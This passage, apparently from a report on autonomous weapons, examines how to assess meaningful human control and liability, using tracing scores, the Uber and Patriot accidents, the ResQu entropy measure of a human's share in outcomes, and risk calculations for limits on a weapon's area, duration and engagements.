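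The proposal addresses three problems of timing: many systems acting at once, systems that act too fast for people, and systems that act so slowly that people stop paying attention. Before signing, the commanders would work with the system in trials and simulations. The simulations would slow down a fast weapon so that people could examine each step, and speed up a slow one to fit weeks of patrol into one session.

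This preparation is useful evidence because it bears on Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility, which are close to what a court would want to know. The person must be free to decide, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and be able to foresee the consequences. For example, a commander who saw the munition mistake a minibus for a radar in simulation cannot later claim that the mistake was unforeseeable.

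Devitt does not specify the legal content of a directive, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for one to work. The medical comparison is also weak because patients who sign a care directive accept the consequences for themselves, whereas the consequences of a commander's directive would fall on strangers. A vague directive ("attack any hostile radar in the region") would identify the signatory without showing that he or she had foreseen any particular outcome.

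### Scoring the tracing condition

Researchers on automated driving have tried to put numbers on the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Their "cascade" method, which Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, summarise, gives each person involved a score on a six-point scale for four aspects:

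1. exerting operational control
2. being involved as a human agent
3. understanding the system and being able to interact with it
4. understanding their moral responsibility for it

For each of the four aspects, the assessor takes the highest score that anyone has. The final score is the lowest of these four. A car that could switch between human and automatic driving scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2 out of 5.

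The table applies the method to use B at the moment of launch, with invented scores.

| Person | Operational control | Involvement | Understands the weapon | Understands own responsibility | Person's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who launches | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Engineer who built the profile | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Colonel who approved the mission | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Highest score for the aspect | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |

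The cascade gives 4 out of 5, the lowest number in the bottom row. The engineer knows about the minibuses but feels no responsibility for strikes, and the two officers accept responsibility without knowing about the minibuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this gap, but the cascade still gives a high score because it combines the best qualities of different people.

A stricter version would find each person's lowest score first and then take the best of those. With *s* for the score of person *i* on aspect *j*, the two versions are:

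Cascade: minⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ = 4

Stricter version: maxᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ = 2

The second result cannot be higher than the first, and a large difference means that knowledge and responsibility lie with different people. If the engineer's test results reach the launching officer and raise that officer's understanding from 2 to 4, both versions give 4. The stricter version suits criminal trials, which depend on what a particular defendant knew. The cascade suits state responsibility better, because the state answers for both the engineer and the officers if they all work for it.

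The scores are matters of opinion. Verhagen and colleagues discussed the cascade with five experts on meaningful human control. Most found it valuable, and none knew a better way to quantify tracing. All five wanted to see the four separate scores as well as, or instead of, the final one. They also rejected a pass mark, saying that the scores are too subjective and that designers should aim for the highest score they can reach. These objections would also apply to a treaty that required a minimum score, such as 4 out of 5.

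One of the experts suggested making the third aspect more objective by asking operators what the robot will do in a given situation and then letting it act. For example, an assessor could ask the officer in use B to predict whether the munition will attack in each of 20 simulated flights. Eighteen correct predictions would be good evidence of understanding, while 11 would be hardly better than chance.

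Asking people whether they feel responsible is less useful for judging liability. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people drive a simulated car whose automation would silently steer towards a motorcyclist unless they intervened. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how responsible they had felt and how much control they had. Such ratings can help designers improve a steering wheel, but a court could still find a driver liable who felt no responsibility, and a driver might feel entirely responsible for a crash they had no chance of avoiding.

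Researchers have done less work of this kind on weapons. The lawyer Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into five parts: awareness, choice of weapon, predictability, limits on context and accountability. Calvert (2025) objects in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that this framework concentrates on the operator, although many other people influence an autonomous weapon.

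### The operator as a moral crumple zone

A method that looks only at the operator may find someone to blame who had little power over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, operators received much of the blame, although confusing automated systems had helped to mislead them.

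In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) describes the military equivalent as a poorly trained and uninformed person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. She calls this person a rubber stamp and a likely "legal and moral scapegoat".

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how the operator can be the one blamed. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines it as one of three crashes analysed for tracing. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian six seconds before hitting her. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that hard braking was needed, but emergency braking was disabled and the car was not designed to alert the driver. The driver, who was distracted, reacted less than a second before the impact. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and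 received three years' probation.

The driver had some power, since a person watching the road might have seen the pedestrian in time. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers took 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. Even if the car had raised an alarm when it determined that it had to brake, the remaining 1.3 seconds would have been too short for even the fastest of those drivers.

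The Patriot accidents of 2003 had many of the same features but a different outcome. In March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They could not see the full air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. In April, Patriots also shot down an American F/A-18 misidentified as a missile, killing the pilot.

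The crew that fired on the Tornado would have done well on a simple test of liability, because they were trained, on duty and able to withhold fire. Yet the British inquiry found causes in the classification rules, firing doctrine, training, missing communications and the aircraft's own equipment. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, an American advisory panel, found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more involvement and control. No prosecution of the crews is publicly known.

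The Patriot crews could therefore have become moral crumple zones, but the published inquiries did not treat them as such. The outcome was closer to a responsibility gap, because there were many causes and no one was taken to court. The case also combined three difficulties that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists for autonomous military systems: they may act without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allied forces. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, argues that decades of using these systems have created an unspoken norm about the appropriate human role. If so, states may judge new weapons by a standard that developed from the practice of crews who had a minute to decide and were used to trusting the screen.

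Public opinion is unlikely to protect operators from blame. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments in which 780 people read about a hospital patient who died after software wrongly gave the patient low priority. Participants blamed the nurse who operated the software about equally whether she had to approve its decisions or only supervised them. In the second experiment, they blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more when the story did not meet the tracking and tracing conditions, but the blame on the nurse did not change significantly. This suggests that exposing a bad design leads people to blame others more without blaming the operator less, though judges may reason more carefully than people reading a short story about a hospital.

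An assessor can look for a crumple zone before an accident by testing what a capable operator could do. Verhagen and colleagues discuss a suitable measure, the *hit rate*, or the share of situations needing intervention in which the operator intervenes. If alert, well-trained crews stop only 30 of 100 mistaken engagements in an exercise, the hit rate is 30 per cent, and the armed forces should not plan to blame the crew for the other 70. One expert in that study described overload as the operator having less capacity than responsibility.

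### Moving liability up

One response is to hold someone more powerful liable, as Miller's proposal to write duties and penalties into military roles would do. For instance, an armed force could make one named colonel responsible for approving each target profile, and make it an offence to approve one without reading the test results. This would avoid the main weakness of Article 28, because the colonel would be liable for his or her own failure and nobody would have to prove that a subordinate had committed a crime.

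Developers are harder to hold liable. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists in a war crime must normally act for the purpose of facilitating it, and an engineer who overlooked minibuses when developing the weapon had no such purpose. The engineer may also have finished the work years before the war began. National laws on defective products or gross negligence might apply if they do not exempt military equipment.

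States can pay compensation even when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would legally require states to compensate people for serious violations by autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone had acted wilfully. This would give states a reason to buy reliable weapons, though it could not replace a criminal conviction.

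Liability can also move up the chain of command on paper only. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 11 experts, warns that nominal liability differs from real responsibility. A colonel who must sign for every target profile, but never receives the test data and cannot refuse without ending their career, is as much a crumple zone as the crew. The assessor should therefore ask both the colonel and the officer who launches the munition what they knew about its errors and what they could have done about them.

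## Calculating the human share in the outcome

An officer can have full authority over every strike and still make almost no difference to which strikes go ahead. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) sets out a way to measure that difference. It defines the human share as the proportion of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything the machine contributed is known. The share is 0 if knowing the machine's contribution makes every outcome predictable, and 1 if it does not help predict the outcome at all.

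Douer and Meyer call this share "causal responsibility". They distinguish it from an operator's assigned duties, from legal liability and from moral responsibility.

### Entropy, the measure of uncertainty

The model measures uncertainty as *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, an event with one chance in four carries 2 bits, and a certain event carries none. Entropy is the average surprise, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

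H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

If a commander approves half of all proposed strikes, the next decision has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. If the commander approves 80 per cent, the entropy is (0.8 × 0.32) + (0.2 × 2.32) = 0.72 bits. It is lower because an observer who always guessed "approved" would usually be right. If the commander approves every strike, the entropy is 0.

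*Conditional entropy*, written H(Z|Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y.

### The formula and its assumptions

The human share is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's contribution is known, divided by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that follows, such as attack or no attack. Y covers everything on the machine's side, including what its sensors recorded, how it analysed the readings and which action it selected. In the simplest case, the software recommends one of two actions and a person makes the final decision. Y is then the recommendation, and Z is the person's decision.

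The formula attributes to the person everything that Y leaves unexplained, so it assumes that nothing else adds randomness. It also assumes that the behavior of the person and the machine is stable, and that a long record of their decisions is representative. An officer who is learning or getting tired breaks this assumption, so Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) develops a version for changing conditions and warns of a "Responsibility Cliff", because the human share is sensitive to any drop in a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets, for example through fatigue.

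The original model also does not account for the time spent on each decision. An officer who takes two seconds over each file gets the same score as one who takes two hours, if their decisions follow the same pattern.

### An officer who overrides the software

In a simplified version of use C, the software marks half of the files "attack" and half "no attack", and the officer overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often.

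Suppose the officer overrides the recommendation 20 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 80 per cent confidence, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty (entropy). The officer approves half the files, so without knowing the recommendation the uncertainty is 1 bit. The human share is 0.72 / 1 = 0.72.

| Share of recommendations overridden | Uncertainty left after the recommendation | Human share |
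|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.722 bits | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.286 bits | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.08 |

This officer changed one outcome in 20 but has a share of 0.29, because rare events are more surprising and so add more to the share. It does not mean that the officer decided 29 per cent of the strikes.

Small samples make the human share uncertain. An officer who overrides 10 of 1,000 recommendations has an observed rate of 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. The human share could then be between about 0.05 and 0.13.

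The choice of cases matters far more. In the usual version of use C, the officer sees only the people the software has listed. If an assessor calculates the share from that list alone, the recommendation is always "attack", so knowing it does not help to predict the outcome. An officer who rejects 10 names out of 1,000 then scores 1.0, the maximum. If the software picked those names from a population of a million, and the assessor includes everyone it left out, the same officer scores about 0.007. The second calculation is closer to Douer and Meyer's weapon example, which includes the objects that the software classifies as non-targets. A rule that did not specify which cases to count would let a state choose either result.

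### The weapon example

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects objects, classifies each as a target or a non-target, and can attack automatically. An operator can approve or abort any attack, and can also attack an object the software has classified as a non-target. One object in five is a real target.

The operator and the software observe different properties of each object, such as its appearance and its radar signature. Each one's *sensitivity* is the distance between its average readings for targets and for non-targets, in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a sensitivity of 1 means classifying 69 per cent of objects correctly, and 2.3 means 87 per cent. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the software is, and values successes and mistakes the same way its designers do.

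| Software's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The operator has the final say on every attack, but the human share is still low whenever the software is much better than the operator at recognising targets, because a rational operator defers to it. Douer and Meyer conclude that a simple demand for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack (level 3) or only has the chance to stop it (level 4). This result depends on ignoring time, and time matters a great deal for the ship's gun in use A.

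The human share can rise if the operator and the designers disagree about values. Suppose the software is three times as sensitive as the operator, but the operator considers killing a civilian a far worse mistake than the designers did. The two will then require different amounts of evidence before attacking. If their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, the human share rises from below 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, because the operator can no longer rely on the software's advice. This is the closest the model comes to measuring moral judgement, but the human share would be the same for an operator who cared less about civilians than the designers did.

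These results come from assumed bell curves and a perfectly rational operator, so they show what to expect from a type of system and are not measurements of an actual weapon.

### Calculated, measured and felt shares

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested the model on students playing factory inspectors. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how the software had classified it. They did 100 trials with each of two systems, and the first 50 were mainly for practice. Sixty students took part in the first experiment and 30 in the second.

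The researchers calculated the human share for a perfectly rational inspector, measured the students' share from their decisions, and asked the students how much they had contributed.

| Students' accuracy | Software | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low accuracy | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Low | High accuracy | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| High | Low accuracy | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
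| High | High accuracy | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | High accuracy, same threshold | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | High accuracy, much lower threshold | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the calculated and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, and the measured and felt shares 0.94. The model therefore predicts well which arrangements will give people more influence. It is less reliable at predicting how much influence they will have. When less accurate students used accurate software, their measured share was more than three times the calculated one.

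Those students overestimated their own ability. With the software they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, but the software alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by following the light every time. A higher human share made the results worse. In a targeting cell, similar overconfidence could lead to more attacks on the wrong people.

In the last row, the software flagged 80 per cent of items as defective and was right about only half of them. Students relied on it much less, as the model predicts when users and designers set different thresholds.

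The "felt" column records how much the students thought they had contributed, which is narrower than feeling morally responsible. Their opinion of the software influenced these ratings more than their measured contribution did. The students also answered a separate question about whether a person using the system remained responsible for the process. Less accurate students with accurate software averaged 4.3 out of 7 on this question, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The two questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but these students seem to have thought that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

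Newer studies also suggest that a person's responsibility, as people judge it, may not match their causal share in the outcome. Nyilasy (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, reports that working with AI can increase the responsibility people assign to the human. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people oversaw drones. Participants' sense of moral responsibility differed strongly depending on whether they had a choice of actions or only one, but the number of options (two, four or six) made no significant difference. In the driving simulator study by George and colleagues, ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between two ways of sharing control with the car.

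Researchers are still adapting the approach. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer extended the model to account for how the automation's role is presented to users, and tested it with 400 people. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops an alternative for people and machines moving in the same space. It measures how far one party's actions reduce another's options.

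### A single past strike

Entropy describes a pattern over many decisions, so an investigator cannot calculate it for a single strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two further measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The second rates how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew.

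In one example, a fifth of cases are real threats, and the software flags a case as real. The chance that the threat is real is 72 per cent based on the software's evidence alone, 1 per cent based on the person's observation alone, and 8 per cent based on both. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's, so the person's share of the information is 79 per cent. The person dismisses the warning, but the threat is real.

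To rate the decision, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct answer, −10 to a false alarm and −20 to a missed threat. Dismissing the warning had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. The decision therefore scores 1, meaning it was fully reasonable, even though the person supplied most of the information and the outcome was bad.

The reasonableness score is hard to use for dilemmas because someone has to assign a number to each death. The score also depends on the units used. Acting on the warning scores almost 0 in this example, but dividing all the points by ten would raise its score to 0.2, even though the options' relative values would stay the same.

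### Coin flips and justified agreement

An officer who ignores the files and flips a coin has a human share of 1.0, because the formula counts everything the recommendation fails to predict as the person's contribution, including whims and accidental clicks. An officer who reverses every recommendation has a human share of 0, because the software's output still predicts each decision perfectly.

A minimum share would be dangerous as a treaty rule because an officer could reach a share of 0.5 by reversing 11 per cent of recommendations at random. In 1,000 files, half of them marked "no attack", the officer would order about 55 attacks that the software had advised against, only to satisfy the rule.

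A partial remedy is to record the facts in each file (F) and calculate how much of the officer's share they explain:

share explained by the facts = [H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Y,F)] / H(Z)

Suppose two officers each override 20 per cent of recommendations. The first overrides only for reasons visible in the file, so the recommendation and the file together always predict the decision, and the facts explain all 0.72 bits. The second overrides at random, so the facts explain none of the 0.72 bits. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) similarly counts only the information in a text that comes from the person's input, so the software's randomness does not add to the human share. For targeting, the planted-case test would supply suitable data, though an officer's response to the facts can also be habitual.

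The opposite problem arises when a careful officer agrees with very good software. Suppose each is right 99 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half the files describe real targets. They will agree on about 98 per cent of files, and the officer will score only 0.14, even without ever looking at the software's recommendation. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) explain in *Quantifying causal influences* that two things can be statistically dependent because they share a cause, without either influencing the other. Here the shared cause is the real target, which both the officer and the software recognise.

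Douer and Meyer measure the person's *unique* contribution, and the outcomes would have been nearly the same without this officer. Their measure is useful for deciding whether the officer makes the system more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the officer thought about the strikes.

An assessor can test the recommendation's influence more directly in an exercise by randomly marking otherwise identical files "attack" or "no attack". If officers approve an attack in 90 per cent of the files marked "attack" and 88 per cent of those marked "no attack", the recommendation has little effect on average. Janzing and colleagues show that such averages can hide effects that cancel out, for example if the recommendation makes experienced officers more willing to attack and new ones less willing.

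### Using the share as evidence

The outcome measured must match the decision under review. For the ship's gun in use A, the human share in each shot is close to 0 by design, and the decision that matters is whether to switch the gun to automatic. In use B, the officer's share in what the munition attacks during its third hour of flight is close to 0, but the officer may have had complete control over whether it flew.

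The human share is most useful for checking a claim that people make the final decision. If a ministry makes this claim and the share calculated from its logs is 0.01 over thousands of varied cases, the software's recommendation was enough to predict almost every attack. The ministry would then have to show that its officers had reached the same conclusions independently. A high share is weaker evidence, because it shows only that something other than the recommendation affected the decisions.

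Douer and Meyer hope the measure will protect operators from unjustified liability when they contributed very little. It could help to expose a moral crumple zone, but a low share should not be a defence in itself, since legal fault also depends on what people knew, intended and could have prevented. An officer with a share of 0.08 may still have had the power to reject every name. If that officer knew the next person on the list was a civilian and approved the strike because the software recommended it, the low share would not excuse the approval.

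## Measuring control through limits on the weapon's use

In the third hour of the munition's flight in use B, nobody is making a decision an assessor could test, and the human share in what it attacks is close to zero. The assessor can still measure how much the munition can do. If it can search only a few square kilometres of empty plain for one type of vehicle, and disarms itself after an hour, the officer who launched it can predict fairly precisely what it will do without watching it.

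This fits the ICRC's view that people must control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily the machine itself. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told delegates that this standard is not new, because the law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of any weapon. For example, an artillery crew cannot steer an ordinary shell after firing it, so they control its effects by choosing the aim point, the type of shell and the moment to fire.

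In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook called the standard of meaningful human control useless without further refinement and proposed testing it by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are easier to measure than discernment because they have units.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) described most of the limits that states later discussed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC first held a workshop where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The resulting report concludes that users need reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack.

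To achieve this, people can restrict the weapon itself, control its surroundings (for example, with fences, warnings or a zone closed to civilian ships) or supervise it. The workshop found no combination that suits every use, though most uses need some of each. If one is weak, the others have to be stricter. A ship's crew cannot supervise each shot against many incoming missiles, so the gun in use A needs tight limits on what it fires at and where. An enemy may also jam the radio link to a munition, so a force that relies on an abort command needs limits that work without the link.

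The table gives a unit for each of the main limits and relates it to the two kinds of control.

| Limit | Unit | Use for meaningful control | Use for effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Permitted target profiles, each with a false match rate | The officer can consider the target's value before launch | The profile shows what the officer meant to attack |
| Area | Square kilometres | The officer can find out who is likely to be there | The officer cannot easily deny knowing about a clinic on the map |
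| Duration | Hours after activation | The officer's judgement has less time to go out of date | Fewer changes are unforeseeable |
| Number of engagements | Attacks per authorisation | Someone has to decide again before further attacks | Each authorisation has a name on it |
| Locked mission settings | Changes without a person's approval | The attack stays within what the officer considered | Nobody can blame an unrecorded change |
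| Deactivation | Seconds from command to harmless weapon, and share of commands that work | Someone who sees a new danger can act on it | The records show who could have stopped the attack |

The limit on engagements matters for moral judgement because the value of a target can change after each strike. If a squadron needs only one gap in the enemy's radar coverage, destroying a second radar may achieve little while putting just as many civilians at risk. An officer who has to authorise the second attack separately can take this into account.

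Locked settings mainly help establish who is liable. An assessor can compare the settings and software version at launch with those at the time of the strike, and any change should be recorded with the name of the person responsible. Locking the settings rules out software that keeps learning in flight. The ICRC warns in its position paper that a weapon with such software may use force in ways its user did not foresee.

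An abort command is useful only if someone can see what is happening. A self-destruct timer works without anyone watching, but it is effectively a limit on duration. The ICRC wants a timer wherever timely intervention is not feasible, but says that having one does not in itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

These limits are stricter than some armed forces may want, but they are close to what most already do. According to the ICRC, forces use the majority of autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where they have taken measures to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The munition in use B is less typical because it moves and may have no supervisor.

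### Targets that are military by nature

Earlier versions of the GGE's text restricted LAWS to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not. In its August working paper, the ICRC proposed restoring the restriction with the words "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature."

The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. A munition launched while the troops are using the bus might not reach it until the bus has returned to civilian service.

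The restriction should also reduce mistaken matches. The ICRC's position paper points out that a weapon programmed to detect the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But if soldiers use ordinary utility trucks, a profile of those trucks will also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

The August paper proposed a separate ban on LAWS triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. A soldier can surrender or lose consciousness within seconds, which changes whether an attack is lawful. Limits on area and duration cannot account for such rapid changes. Boulanin and colleagues similarly conclude that weapons aimed at people probably always need more supervision or direct control, while some weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in narrow circumstances.

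Neither proposal protects a bystander next to a real radar, and even with a narrow target profile, the officer may not have done enough to check what the munition will hit. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what the duty to verify targets requires when a weapon selects them.

### Calculating the risk in use B

Area and duration can be combined with two other numbers to estimate how often a weapon will attack something civilian by mistake. One is how often it will come across civilian vehicles that resemble its target, and the other is its false match rate, the share of those vehicles that it mistakes for the target:

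expected wrongful attacks = area × time × look-alikes per km² per hour × false match rate

Suppose the officer in use B sets an area of 20 square kilometres and a time limit of 2 hours. The munition will meet 0.05 look-alikes per square kilometre per hour, and tests put its false match rate at 2 per cent. It should then meet two look-alikes on an average flight and mistake one in fifty of them for a radar:

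20 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.04

If the mistakes are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−0.04) = 3.9%

The table shows how this changes with wider limits or a higher error rate. It currently allows the weapon to attack any number of times.

| Area | Time | False match rate | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² | 2 hours | 2% | 0.04 | 3.9% |
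| 40 km² | 2 hours | 2% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 40 km² | 4 hours | 2% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 20 km² | 2 hours | 10% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 40 km² | 4 hours | 10% | 0.80 | 55% |

Doubling both the area and the time quadruples the expected number of wrongful attacks. An officer who asks for twice the area and twice the time may not realise this.

The formula multiplies area by duration, so it gives the same result for 40 square kilometres over one hour as for 20 square kilometres over two. The shorter flight is usually easier to predict, because the estimate of civilian traffic has less time to go out of date. A rule should therefore limit area and duration separately as well as their product.

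This risk depends as much on the weapon's surroundings as on its settings. If no civilian aircraft can come within range of the ship's gun in use A, the number of look-alikes is zero, and the gun can stay on automatic for days without adding to the risk. In a busy air corridor, even a few minutes on automatic may be too long.

### The effect of allowing only one attack

The munition in use B destroys itself when it attacks, so each one is limited to a single engagement. A drone with several missiles could attack several times, so someone has to set a limit for it.

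If there are no real radars in the area, allowing only one attack hardly changes the first row of the table. The chance of a wrongful attack is still 3.9 per cent, and the expected number of wrongful attacks falls only from 0.04 to 0.039, because two mistakes on one flight were already very unlikely. In the last row, the expected number falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

The limit does more if the weapon is likely to find a real radar, because attacking the radar ends the mission. Suppose the drone would meet two radars on an average flight, at random times, and attack every one it meets. The chance that it uses its only attack on a civilian vehicle is:

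0.04 / 2.04 × (1 − e^(−2.04)) = 1.7%

This is less than half the original risk.

Civilian vehicles also tend to travel together. Suppose all the look-alikes are in convoys of ten, and the software either recognises a whole convoy correctly or mistakes every vehicle in it for a radar. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.04 if the drone has enough missiles, but it now comes from a 0.4 per cent chance of attacking ten vehicles. A limit of one engagement reduces the expected number to 0.004, because the drone could attack only one of the ten. The limit is therefore most useful against repeated errors with the same cause, which are hard to rule out in software.

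### Errors in the field

The false match rate is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. If it is five times as high in war as in tests, the chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from 3.9 to 18 per cent with the same settings. To return to the original risk, the officer would have to reduce the time limit from 2 hours to 24 minutes, or the area to 4 square kilometres.

The factor of five is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because enemies may hack them, feed them false signals or disguise objects. Weather and darkness can also affect their sensors.

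Even a well-run test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If testers show the munition 150 look-alikes and it wrongly matches three, the observed error rate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 per cent. An assessor should use the upper end of the interval and then ask how realistic the test was.

The calculation also leaves out civilians near a real target. If the munition correctly identifies a radar beside a clinic, the number of mistaken matches is zero, even if the strike harms patients in the clinic. An assessor would need a separate estimate of how often people are close enough to a radar to be hurt.

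Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* sets out the steps behind such estimates in order. Commanders first learn about the weapon and the place where they will use it. They then use that knowledge to choose a weapon and set limits on its use. Together, these choices make the weapon's effects more predictable and make it easier to hold someone accountable. In use B, the officer needs the test report and a traffic survey before choosing the area and time limit. The officer can then accept or reject the resulting prediction of 3.9 per cent.

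One of the paper's peer reviewers singled out as important the idea that predictability and accountability are goals of human control, not parts of it. On that view, an assessor who gave points for a small search area and again for the predictability it produces would be counting the same thing twice.

### Wood's case for control with nobody watching

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that limits set in advance can secure both control and responsibility, even if nobody can see or stop the weapon after launch. He objects to definitions of meaningful human control that require a person to control each attack. In his view, these amount to a disguised ban and would also rule out defensive systems that armed forces have used for decades.

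His main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when the bulldozers are parked. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, add a camera, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike. Each restriction rules out some possible outcomes.

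Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, it extends their will, and they remain responsible for the results. A commander who knew the weapon might strike a bulldozer and accepted that risk is therefore responsible if it does. Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside.

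Devitt's advance control directives rest on a similar idea, and she speaks of meaningful human command where direct control is not possible. Ordinary air strikes also depend heavily on earlier decisions. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound through cloud at night. Other people have chosen the target, estimated the civilian harm and selected the bomb. The pilot never sees the compound or makes a legal assessment, and presses the release when the computer indicates the right moment. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across the whole targeting process. But in her example people chose a particular compound, whereas the officer in use B chooses only a type of vehicle.

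Wood makes a strong case for effective control. An officer who has read the error rates, chosen the limits and signed for the risk leaves an investigator plenty of evidence, though a court would still have to decide whether knowingly taking that risk was a crime. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that learn during use. He also says that his argument is not necessarily one in favour of using autonomous weapons.

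Limits on the weapon's use are a less convincing measure of meaningful control as defined here. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. This is a reasonable way to talk about guns, but such a person has not considered whether anyone should die. An officer could likewise enter limits of 20 square kilometres and 2 hours out of habit. To find out whether the officer thought about the people in that area, an assessor would still have to test the decision to launch, for example with planted cases.

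Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets. He thinks people who defer to it hand over their will to the machine, even if they formally approve every strike. His concern applies to use C, where limits on a munition's area and flight time would not improve the officer's decisions about the names on the list. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people only rubber-stamp what the software selects, the weapon may in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

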